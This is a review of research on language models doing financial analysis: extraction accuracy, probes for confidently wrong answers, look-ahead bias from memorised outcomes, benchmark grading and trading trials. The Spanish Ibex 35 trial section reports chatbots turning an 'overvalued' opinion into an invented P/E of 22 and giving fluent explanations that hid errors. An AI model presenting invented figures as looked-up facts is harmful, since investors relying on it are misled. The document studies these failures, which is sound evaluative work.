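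On ordinary financial statements, Claude and GPT described 98% and 99% of their figures correctly, so they would probably make few mistakes reading Brindle's accounts. They had much more trouble with Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings. Its values were in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and have been in dollars since, so a reader needs the filing date to interpret them. When a question asked for a group's combined holding, all three models described fewer than half of their figures correctly, although this result is based on only nine groups. These newer models also still made scale errors. For example, Claude turned a balance of $542 in a JPMorgan document into $0.54 million.

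The set-up was partly responsible for the errors. The models could make only six searches per question and could not open further pages. In a separate check with standard search terms, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions. However, Claude and GPT declined to give about 17% and 18% of the requested items, compared with 3% for DeepSeek, which may have helped their accuracy.

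The marking software also made mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in it, Claude's score for correct descriptions rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. A financial analyst who then checked a sample was slightly stricter than the corrected software. A reported error rate can therefore depend heavily on how carefully the researchers checked their marking.

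### When a model is consistently wrong

Few users can check every figure, so it would help if a model were less confident about its wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 6,100 questions about company filings. Each model answered a question once for marking and then eight more times, and Wang called the first answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

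Repeating a question exposes random slips, which tend to differ each time, but not consistent mistakes. A model that always divides by the wrong year's revenue will give the same wrong answer nine times. For the same reason, it may assign a high probability to the words of its answer and output "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. In the largest group of confident errors (38–53%, depending on the model), the written reasoning contained all the right inputs but the result was wrong. A user who checked only the inputs against the filing would miss these errors.

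Wang therefore looked for signs of error inside the network. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. Wang recorded the list from a layer two-thirds of the way through and averaged it over the whole answer. A probe, which is a simple statistical formula, then predicted whether the answer was right from a weighted sum of these numbers. Wang fitted the weights to answers already marked right or wrong and tested the probe on questions about other documents.

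Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random from the confident ones, the probe scores the wrong one as more suspicious 70–77% of the time. The best of the ordinary signals, such as word probabilities or the model's rating of its own answer, did so 55–63% of the time. The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline, because in a pilot, a probe of an untrained network with random connections reached about 63% across all answers by picking up surface features of the text, compared with 79% for the trained Qwen3-8B.

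The probe can help decide which answers a person should check. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B and has time to review 200. At the model's accuracy in the study, about 301 of the 1,000 would be wrong. Reviewers would catch about 60 of those errors if they picked answers at random, about 111 if they used the model's assessment of its own answers, and about 135 if they used the probe. Even with the probe, about 166 of the 800 unchecked answers would be wrong, or about one in five, so the firm still couldn't rely on them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught no more errors than a combination of the ordinary signals.

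The method is also unavailable to people who use ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers could use it, but would have to train a new probe for each kind of task, because a probe trained on one set of financial questions did much worse on another. Wang didn't test large models or the reasoning modes of current ones, so the 15–23% error rate should not be applied to them.

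### A famous investor's method, or only the reputation

A model can also get every figure right and still apply the wrong method. Chen and Qu tested whether models know how nine famous investors make decisions, or only what they are known for. They broke each investor's method into a series of "gates", each with conditions for continuing or rejecting the investment. In their version of Warren Buffett's method, the first gate is whether he understands the business. They count pharmaceutical companies as outside his competence, so an answer that goes on to discuss such a company's P/E ratio fails, even if the discussion is good.

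Familiar phrases can hide this kind of mistake. "Margin of safety" is associated with both Buffett and his teacher Benjamin Graham. In Chen and Qu's account, Graham meant a price below two-thirds of a company's net assets, while Buffett means a price well below the value of its expected cash. A Graham-style analysis of Brindle would therefore start with the value of its factories, stock and other assets, minus its debts. A chatbot that valued the company at $53 from its future cash and called this Graham's margin of safety would be using his term for a different method.

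In the main trial, four models answered from memory, and other models judged the answers. The judges gave each answer an overall rating that covered its steps, sources and style, and a separate gate score, both from 0 to 1. The gate score depends on whether the answer named each gate, reached the right verdict on it and included the necessary details.

| Model | Describing a method: overall rating | Describing a method: gate score | Applying it to a case: overall rating | Applying it to a case: gate score |
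|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Claude's answers earned an almost perfect overall rating for applying a method, but a much lower gate score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched Claude and GPT on the gates despite its lower overall ratings. Chen and Qu conclude that the overall rating rewards fluent prose and hides gaps in the procedure. The three stronger models usually named the right gates but reached the wrong verdict or left out some conditions. One would expect this from a model that had learned how people talk about Buffett better than how to apply his rules.

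The evidence is preliminary, as Chen and Qu stress. The tested models didn't all have the same judge, and the one that judged the two Gemini models was probably stricter. Only 12 of the questions about applying a method had gate scores. The two scales also measure different things, so scores of 0.95 on one and 0.57 on the other don't prove a shortfall of 0.38. No human expert took the test for comparison. The investors also don't always follow a fixed procedure. Buffett, for example, called airlines a terrible business, bought $7.7 billion of airline shares in 2016, and sold them at a loss in 2020.

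Giving the model relevant text seems to help. In a pilot with ten questions and two cheaper models, adding a few passages about the investor's principles raised the overall rating from 0.65 to 0.81 for one model and from 0.69 to 0.84 for the other. Adding the fuller source material behind the correct answer raised the ratings only to 0.73 and 0.72. A user who wants a Graham-style analysis could therefore try pasting in the passage where Graham defines the rule, instead of only naming him.

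### Newer models with tools

Most people who use a current chatbot for research will let it search and calculate. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has measured this kind of work in its Finance Agent series since 2025. OpenAI's o3 led the first version with 48.3%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.37% on *Finance Agent v1.1*. Vals AI then replaced the easier lookup questions with harder ones and required more exact numbers. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score on *Finance Agent v2*, with 57.86%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69% on a later version in November. Because the test has become harder, the rise from 48% to 69% probably understates the progress.

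Gemini 3.5 Flash led this test although it came last in Chen and Qu's. Part of the difference may come from the strict judge, but the tasks were also very different. Chen and Qu's models had to remember an investor's method, while Vals AI's could search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. The leading models used the calculator more than any other tool, while the weaker ones spent more of their effort on searching. That doesn't show that using the calculator caused the better scores, since a model has to find the right inputs first.

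In June, the best models scored above 70% on questions about earnings and on general questions about filings. They scored 45–50% on adjusting companies' accounts and comparing their valuations. On financial modelling, the category closest to valuing Brindle, no model scored above 23%. Lu and colleagues' agents produced useful workbooks in July, which seems to conflict with these scores, but Vals AI's marking was much stricter. It gives no credit for an answer that misses an essential fact or number. In one valuation task, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the expected figures and still failed most of the checks.

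Simpler tests no longer help compare the best models. In August 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *CorpFin*, a test on long loan contracts, were within two points of each other, led by Claude Opus 5 with 73.19%. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had levelled off. Because scores levelled off well short of 100%, either the models share a weakness or some expected answers are ambiguous or wrong. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, likewise describe tests of financial data extraction as largely saturated. They work for Samaya AI, whose own product leads their benchmark, so their ranking deserves little weight, but the saturation they describe fits the high scores for ordinary accounts in *NumTrace*.

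### What a correct answer leaves open

Vals AI requires every question to have a single, unambiguous answer. The value of a Brindle share depends mostly on how fast the company will grow, but a test of this kind can't include that question because it has no such answer. A high score shows that a model can find and process the inputs to a valuation, but not that it can choose a sensible growth rate.

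Even for a question about the past, an answer key can oversimplify. One of Vals AI's published examples asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers rebates in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The model answered that Centene as a whole had spent more than the required share in both years, but that some local plans had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. It lost marks because the expected answer was that the company had owed no rebate in either year. If the news report the model cited is accurate, the model's answer was more informative than the key.

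A correct result can also come from the wrong inputs. If a chatbot used a 10% discount rate and 5% growth for Brindle instead of 9% and 4%, it would get $31.50. This is within 1% of the correct $31.20, so Wang's marking, which allowed a 2% difference, would have accepted it. *FinFIRST (2026)* criticises the published grader of the original Finance Agent test for assessing an answer's content but not the quality of the search or reasoning behind it. In *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and Katz (2026) instead marked each step, such as the choice of source, accounting definition and calculation. They found that a correct final answer was a useful but imperfect sign of sound work. The best system earned 58.8% of the points.

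*Frontier Financial Judgement* (Harris, 2026) tested judgement directly. Models assessed whether news items were new and important enough to affect a share's value, and their answers were compared with those of professional analysts. The best model matched all of the analysts' labels for 52.4% of the items. This figure is only a rough indication, because the test comes from a company, Sonto, and requires agreement on every label. Analysts can also be wrong, and those in Hu and Zhao's study predicted shares' performance no better than random ratings would have.

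## Historical forecasting tests, and the problem of remembered outcomes

Researchers can also judge a model by comparing its forecasts with what later happened, and these tests provide the best evidence that language models can do financial analysis. In one well-known study, GPT-4 predicted share price movements from news headlines. In another, it predicted changes in profits from anonymised company accounts, more accurately than professional analysts. But many of these tests use years that the model's training text already covers, so the model can get a forecast right by remembering the outcome.

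### Predicting prices from headlines

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) avoided this problem by using news published after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The headlines in the 2025 version of the study run from October 2021 to May 2024 and cover 4,123 American companies. The prompt told the model to act as a financial expert and say whether a headline was good or bad for a named company's share price in the short term. The model had to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN and add one sentence of explanation. The researchers scored these answers as +1, −1 and 0, respectively.

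Judging some headlines required more than spotting positive words. In December 2023, the health insurer Cigna dropped its attempt to buy a rival, Humana, and said it would buy back its own shares. A commercial news-scoring service rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shareholders could no longer expect the premium that a buyer usually pays.

The researchers then simulated a portfolio that bought the shares with positive scores and bet against those with negative scores. About four-fifths of the headlines appeared outside trading hours, and for these the results were:

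| | First reaction | Later drift |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Last closing price before the news to the next opening price | That opening price to the same day's close |
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 93.3% | 58% |
| Average daily return before costs | 3.06% | 0.34% |

The 93.3% is the share of days on which the whole portfolio would have gained, not the share of headlines that GPT-4 judged correctly. It shows that the model understood how investors would take the news. But someone who learned the news from the headline could have earned only the drift, not the 3.06%, because the price had already moved by the time the market opened. The drift exists because some investors react slowly.

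Trading costs can easily exceed the drift. The strategy replaced nearly all of its holdings every day, both the shares it bought and those it bet against. If buying and selling a share cost 0.20% in total, trading would have cost about 0.38% a day, more than the 0.34% the strategy earned before costs. At half that cost, it would have made money. About three-quarters of the drift came from betting against companies with bad news, which many private investors cannot or do not do. Someone who only bought on good news would have averaged 0.08% a day before costs, so even a cost of 0.10% would have produced a loss.

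The profits also shrank over time. The Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset by how much its returns fluctuate, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices may be reacting faster as more investors use language models, but data from one short period can't rule out other causes.

### Predicting profits from anonymous accounts

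Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a task closer to an analyst's work. They showed it a company's balance sheet and income statement in a standard format, without the company's name, the dates or any commentary, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. The full sample has 150,678 sets of accounts from 1968 to 2021.

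The researchers used a simple prompt to ask the model for only a forecast. They also used a guided prompt to have it work as an analyst might, by noting important changes, calculating financial ratios, and interpreting them before making a forecast. They compared the results with forecasts from analysts and from statistical models built for the task.

| Forecaster | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Assuming last year's change will repeat | 49% |
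| GPT-4 with the simple prompt | 52% |
| Analysts, within a month of the last results | 53% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the last results | 57% |
| GPT-4 with the guided prompt | 60% |
| Specialised neural network | 60% |

It is impressive that a general-purpose model matched a network trained specifically to predict earnings. The comparison with analysts is less impressive, because always predicting a rise would have beaten their early forecasts. Earnings rose in about 55.5% of the cases in the full sample, and the guided prompt was only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting a rise. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT read companies' earnings announcements and predicted earnings less accurately than analysts did.

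GPT-4's written analysis seems to contain useful information. The researchers trained a separate network on that text alone, and its forecasts were 59% accurate. This doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the forecast, because text arguing for a rise also reveals GPT-4's answer. The gap between the two prompts is more persuasive evidence, because a model that simply remembered a company's results should have had less need to calculate ratios first.

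### How memory can look like foresight

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in 2026 to choose ten shares "as of December 2019". Its training text includes years of articles about how the pandemic lifted the shares of the video-call company Zoom and the vaccine maker Moderna. If it chooses both, a backtest, which tries out a strategy on past data, will show a large profit that no investor in 2019 could have expected. Letting a forecast use information from after its supposed date is called look-ahead bias.

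Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates and past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Telling it to ignore later information didn't help. The researchers told the model to use nothing it had learned about the years after 2010, then asked whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were few such quarters.

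They also argue that no score on events from the training period can prove forecasting skill. If a model correctly "predicts" in a 2019 test that Brindle's profits will rise, it may have analysed the accounts or remembered the result, and its answer would look the same. A poor score is ambiguous too, because a model told to ignore later events may only be imitating a less informed forecaster.

The bias can affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. It wouldn't change if the task were to copy Brindle's debt from its 2019 report. But it could change if the task were to rate the tone of a 2007 article about house prices, because anyone who knows about the 2008 crash may find warnings in it that readers at the time missed.

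In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) found that a model's measurements predicted outcomes better when the prompt revealed what the researchers wanted to predict, but only for dates before the model's training cutoff.

### Measuring what a model remembers

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) presents a test for whether memory is inflating the accuracy of a particular set of forecasts. An earlier version, presented as *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), estimated how likely the prompt was to have appeared in the training text. The June 2026 revision measures whether the model reports remembering the outcome.

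The researchers give the model a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before it produces a word, it assigns a probability to each, and the researchers add two of them together:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP stands for "lookahead propensity". A value near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means it gives a "don't know" response. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The day before, Kodak had announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares then rose by roughly 318%.

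In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and rates it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), much as in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study. A regression then estimates the weights a, b and c:

next-day return = a × rating + b × LAP + c × (rating × LAP) + other factors

If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better when the model appears to remember the outcome, which suggests that memory is affecting them.

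Gao and colleagues tested 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, all within Llama's training period. On average, a rating one step better was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. Where LAP was 0, meaning the model had no apparent memory of the outcome, the difference was 0.14%, about a third smaller than the average. Where LAP was 1, it was 0.30%. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP raised the effect by about 32% of its average size. In a similar test that predicted companies' investment from transcripts of their investor calls, the increase was 12%.

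LAP fell almost to zero in 2024, after the training cutoff, and its link to the accuracy of the ratings was no longer significant. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that memory had caused the link. The evidence is weaker than it seems because LAP was close to zero for every company, which left hardly any variation to test. News coverage could also explain the earlier link, since the days a model remembers are also days with heavy coverage, when headlines may matter more. Better evidence for memory is that, before the cutoff, the model's answers predicted returns even when it was given no headline.

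The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, when a one-step improvement was associated with a 0.44% higher return. Llama could not have remembered those returns, so at least some of its ability to read news does not depend on remembering outcomes.

### Remedies and their limits

Testing on dates after the model's training cutoff is the most reliable remedy, but it leaves little data. A new model may have only a few months to test on, and a short period can make a poor strategy look good. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) explains that trials run in real time avoid the problem of remembered outcomes altogether.

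Hiding names lets researchers use more years, but models can often identify the company from the remaining text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a furniture company's call with investors after removing every name, number, place and date. The model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognised every anonymised call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

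Hiding company names can also improve forecasts. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Glasserman and Lin found that simulated trades did better when based on GPT's ratings of anonymous headlines than on its ratings of the original headlines, even within the training period. If remembered outcomes had been the main influence, the original headlines should have produced better trades. GPT's general knowledge of a company probably interfered with its rating of the news, which fits the effect of reputation that Cuccarese found in stock rankings.

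The accounts that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 were harder to recognise than a transcript, and the model could not make an informed guess at the company or the year. It also predicted earnings for 2023 about as well as those for earlier years, although its training data ended in April 2023. Levy (2026), however, argues in *Caution Ahead* that memory may account for much of the apparent skill of commercial models. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Levy found that altering the figures in financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance. The models may have recognised the original accounts, but changing the figures may also have destroyed the information that a good analyst would use. The forecasts for 2023 are better evidence, so GPT-4 probably had some real skill at this task, though a single year can't show how much.

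Sarkar and Vafa (2024) recommend using models whose training text stops before the period under study. This removes the bias if the dates of the texts are right. Training such models is expensive, so they tend to be much smaller than commercial ones, and a weak result may only mean that the model is less capable.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to get the same effect without retraining the large model. They train one small model on text that the large one should forget and another on text that it should keep. Each model gives every possible next token a score, and the software combines them:

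adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the "forget" model gives the name of a company bought in a later merger a much higher probability than the "keep" model does, that name becomes less likely to appear. The method made Google's Gemma 3 recall fewer mergers, but it can fail when the small models use a different answer format from the large one. Lopez-Lira and colleagues would caution that a model may still use an outcome it no longer mentions.

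Another idea is to detect forecasts contaminated by the model's memory of outcomes and discard them before trading. In March 2026, the first version of *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reported that this improved the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. The researchers withdrew the claim in the second version. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. They had also treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio roughly 4.5 times. After they corrected these errors, no filter beat the unfiltered forecasts, and dropping the weakest of the seven models worked better than any filter.

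The researchers' detection scores mainly reflected which model had produced a forecast. Once they adjusted for this, the scores were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying which models had a given date in their training data. All seven models were small, so a filter might work better on large ones, but for now filtering is not enough reason to assume that a backtest is clean.

### How much skill is left

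Performance drops most when a model has to choose investments. In *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), standard models' excess returns fell by more than 15 percentage points outside their training period, while the returns of models trained only on older text stayed stable. *MemTrial* (2026) had models divide money among asset classes every month. With dates hidden and returns adjusted for risk, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. GPT-5 mini went from 0.14 points ahead to 0.07 behind. Markets also changed between the two periods, but five of the six models with published cutoffs trailed the equal split afterwards.

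Skill at reading news holds up much better when the model cannot have seen the outcomes. Roy and colleagues describe a study in which models trained only on older text predicted next-day returns from news about as well as a much larger standard model, which suggests that the bias was modest there. *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing* (Anic, Barbon and colleagues, 2025) used a small version of GPT-4o to choose among S&P 500 shares that had already risen strongly, based on recent news about each company. This improved on a plain momentum strategy, and the results were stronger after the model's cutoff than before it. However, the part of the test that memory could not have affected lasted only 15 months, from January 2024 to March 2025.

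The difference makes sense because a headline contains most of what a model needs to judge whether news is good, so memory adds relatively little. A request to choose investments for a past date supplies much less information, so the model has to draw on its training text, which includes the outcome.

Exchange rates are a useful intermediate case because the input consists of economic figures. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o about 175,000 economic announcements from 1996 to 2024. Each announcement included the new figure, the previous one and the forecast, but no date. GPT-4o judged whether the news would strengthen or weaken the currency. A simulated strategy then bought the two currencies with the best balance of news and bet against the two with the worst. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was above 0.7.

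When Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each announcement, it was right only 5.6% of the time, compared with about 3.4% for random guessing among 29 years. Izadyar also compared it with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended two years earlier. If memory had produced the profits, GPT-3.5 should have fallen behind in those two years, but the gap was not significant. These checks make simple recall unlikely, though nearly all of the announcements came from GPT-4o's training period. The model may also have learned general lessons from those decades that an investor in 1996 could not have known, such as which kinds of news moved currencies.

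### A price forecast is not a valuation

Even if a model predicted price moves from headlines without remembering any outcomes, that would not show that it can value a company. Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt contains no share price, earnings or growth rate. Suppose Brindle wins an order that makes each share worth $2 more. The right answer to the prompt is YES whether the shares cost $25 or $60. But even if free cash grew by 6% a year, the order would raise the value of each share only from $53 to $55, so the shares would still be too expensive at $60. A trader who bought at the opening price and sold that afternoon might make money, while someone who held the shares for ten years could do badly.

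GPT-4 correctly judged how investors would react to earnings reports and clinical trial results, which can change a company's value a great deal, but prices adjusted to this news at once and left no significant drift. The profitable drift instead followed news such as share dealings by company insiders, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences. The strategy profited from other investors' slow reactions, which takes skill but doesn't require estimating what the shares are worth.

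Kim and colleagues' test is closer to fundamental analysis, because GPT-4 worked from accounts and calculated ratios. In a simulation, a portfolio based on its forecasts earned an abnormal return of more than 12% a year, which suggests that the forecasts contained information not yet reflected in prices. But GPT-4's main task was only to predict whether earnings would rise the next year. Brindle's earnings rise at both 4% and 6% growth, so even predictions that were always correct would not show whether the share was worth $31.20 or $53.

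## Trading trials that checked the reasoning as well as the returns

A real-time trial avoids look-ahead bias, but it doesn't show whether a profit came from sound analysis. In a few recent trials, researchers also examined the reasons the models gave.

### Thirty-five Spanish shares and three ways of asking

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work for Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity from April 2025 to January 2026. At the start of each month, they asked each chatbot to score every company in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, from 0 to 1 on how well it expected the shares to do that month. In a simulated portfolio, they then bought the five shares with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest, betting that those five would fall.

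They asked in three ways. The simple question left the method to the chatbot. The structured one prescribed a formula. In the supervised version, people went through the structured answers score by score and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. (The paper calls this "chain-of-thought reasoning", but the main difference is the human reviewer.)

The formula had six parts:

| Part | Weight | Measures |
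|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 20% | P/E; share price relative to net assets |
| Growth | 20% | Growth in earnings and in revenue |
| Financial health | 15% | Debt; return on shareholders' money |
| Price trend | 15% | Momentum; an index of recent gains against recent losses |
| Industry | 15% | Industry growth; outlook |
| Sentiment | 15% | Tone of the past month's news; analysts' recommendations |

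This differs greatly from the valuation of Brindle. Momentum makes up 60% of the price-trend score, or 9% of the total score, so momentum and sentiment together account for 24% of the total, more than valuation. A chatbot that followed the formula perfectly would still have partly repeated popular opinion, because the researchers' instructions required it.

### Where the scores went wrong

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sorted the errors they found into four classes:

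| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Using the accounts of Amadeus Fire for a different company, Amadeus IT Group; combining 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| Interpreting it | Treating a low P/E as a bad sign; turning a description of a company as "overvalued" into a P/E of 22 |
| Calculating | Giving a weighted score of 0.71 where the inputs give 0.56; replacing missing earnings with zero |
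| Checking and explaining | Admitting that a figure was wrong and then using it again; giving every bank the same default score of 0.85 |

The invented P/E of 22 is the most troubling of these. The chatbot turned somebody's opinion that a share was expensive into a number, which then looked like independent evidence for that opinion. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the chatbot hadn't looked the figure up.

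Some of the calculation errors are easy to catch. Suppose Brindle scores 0.7 on its P/E and 0.4 on its price relative to net assets. With the formula's weights of 60% and 40%, its valuation score is 0.58. Any weighted average of these two scores must lie between 0.4 and 0.7, but the chatbots repeatedly produced averages outside the range of the scores being averaged.

The low P/E is a less clear case. The prompt named the ratio but didn't specify whether a low value should raise the score. A low P/E is conventionally a point in a company's favor, but it can also be a sign of slow growth, so a chatbot that lowered the score because of it may not have misunderstood the ratio.

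The explanations were equally coherent whether the numbers were right or wrong, so mistakes often went unnoticed. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this the "fluency trap". They don't report how often the mistakes occurred, because they think any rate would depend too much on the prompt, the model and chance. That worry is reasonable, but without even a rough count, a reader can't tell whether a chatbot used the wrong company's accounts once in ten months or every week, or how many errors were large enough to move a share into or out of the portfolio.

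The chatbots also improved during the trial. In April 2025 their search tools were new and unreliable. By January 2026 they calculated better and invented fewer figures, though all four classes of error still occurred. The list of errors is therefore useful for deciding what to check in a chatbot's answer, but not for judging how reliable the models of late 2026 are.

### Ten months of returns

The table gives each portfolio's average monthly excess return over the Ibex 35, in percent. The last row gives the proportion of all 35 shares for which the chatbots correctly predicted whether the share would beat the index.

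| | Simple question | Formula | Formula with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 2.24 | 3.04 |
| Correct predictions | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

The simple question, which is closest to what most private investors would ask, produced no advantage that could be distinguished from luck. The other two results look impressive. An advantage of 3.04% a month compounds to about 43% a year. Almost no professional investor has sustained that for long, which is itself a reason to suspect that luck played a part.

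The paper marks all four supervised results as significant, but it uses thresholds meant for large samples. With only ten months of data, a result needs a t-value (the average divided by its margin of uncertainty) of about 2.26 to be significant at the usual 5% level. ChatGPT's 2.02 and DeepSeek's 1.68 fall short. Gemini and Perplexity pass both with the formula alone and with supervision, so the evidence that the formula works is stronger than the evidence that supervision helps.

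The proportion of correct predictions, in the last row of the table, is less impressive than the returns. Compared with the simple question, the formula produced fewer than one extra correct prediction a month among the 35 shares. Human correction slightly lowered the proportion, although the average return rose. The profits depended on the ten shares at the ends of each ranking, where a few large price moves can make a big difference.

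Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk subtract the index's return but don't adjust for styles such as momentum, which the formula was designed to reward, so a mechanical strategy could have earned some of the excess return. They also don't describe deducting trading costs, which would have reduced what an investor kept.

### Who did the analysis?

Even if the supervised returns were entirely real, the chatbot and its human supervisors would have produced them together. The supervisors who corrected the scores knew which company was which, what a P/E means and when a figure was out of date. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe the result as a collaboration. They also treat it as an upper limit on what a chatbot could achieve, but the trial can't separate the chatbot's contribution from the supervisors'.

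The formula makes the problem worse. Only the industry outlook and the tone of the news, which make up 18% of the total weight, clearly require interpreting text. Most of the rest consists of figures that a data service could supply to a spreadsheet. As the supervisors removed errors, the scores moved closer to what the spreadsheet would have produced without any language model. Running that spreadsheet alongside the chatbots would have been an easy and very informative control.

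The supervisors may also have had a small timing advantage. The simulated portfolio traded on the first trading day of the month, but some corrections came later. The supervisors were supposed to use only information from before the cutoff, but by then they could have seen how the shares had started the month.

### Giving the chatbots official filings

The researchers also gave three of the chatbots the documents each company had filed with the regulator in the previous month. Each chatbot scored the company from these documents, and the researchers averaged that score with the original one. They left out Gemini because its free version couldn't read attachments when the trial began.

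With filings, the average return for the simple question rose from 0.35% to 1.02% a month, and the paper concludes that official documents make recommendations more accurate. The 0.35% includes Gemini, however. A fairer comparison uses the same chatbots on both sides, and because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents to the end, it is worth looking at the results without it too. (The rows without filings are averages of the individual results above.)

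| Average monthly excess return (%) | Simple question | Formula | Formula with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| The same three with filings | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | −0.1 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| The same two with filings | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Filings improved results for the simple question and lowered the supervised returns in both comparisons. For the formula, the result depends on whether DeepSeek is included. One explanation is that an unsupervised chatbot benefits from reliable facts, while a corrected score gets worse when it is averaged with an uncorrected one. But averaging two noisy scores tends to improve on either of them, so a second score from any source might have produced some of the gain for the simple question. With ten months of data, all of these differences could also be due to chance.

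### Four remedies

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recommend four precautions:

1. Have the chatbot show its assumptions and calculations before it gives a conclusion.
2. Ask for the source of every figure, and open the source, because a chatbot can invent a reference or misread a real one.
3. Have the chatbot check its answer for impossible or inconsistent numbers.
4. Keep a knowledgeable person in charge throughout.

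These four recommendations are sensible, but the trial didn't test any of them separately. The third also conflicts with the study's finding that chatbots asked to fix a mistake often confidently gave a correction that repeated it. The study's suggestion of recalculating the numbers with separate software is safer. The fourth is the hardest for a beginner to follow, because someone who can spot the accounts of the wrong company needs the chatbot's help much less. And a person can follow all four and still confirm only that the chatbot applied a formula correctly, not that the formula is any good.

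### Plausible arguments with little connection to events

*AStockArena* and *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* measure the gap between how well an argument reads and how well it is supported. The second paper collected 201,247 investment decisions by 151 fund managers and popular commentators, many of them on YouTube. It gave models an investor's profile and some market events and asked for an investment case. Another language model then scored each case from 0 to 5 on how well it was tied to the events and how plausible its logic was.

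| Model | Tied to events | Plausible logic | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 3.8% |

The models' plausibility scores are almost identical, but their scores for the tie to events differ widely. Qwen3-Max wrote the most plausible cases and had the least support for them, yet made the second-highest profit. A reader could not have judged either the models' grounding or their profits from how convincing they were.

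The headline claim that four of the five models beat the human expert's profit is doubtful. The results list only four models, and a model that matched the expert on profit and proportion of winning trades should have received 5 points for outcome. GPT-5 scored 3.1 out of 10 in total, with 2.95 from reasoning, which leaves only 0.15 for outcome. In another example, three models bought the same Japanese index on the same news, with reported returns of 2.44%, 0.70% and −15.67%. The last two holding periods ended a week apart, so the index would have had to lose nearly 16% and recover all of it within days. These errors make the profit figures less credible than the contrast between plausibility and grounding, although that contrast relies on an automated judge.

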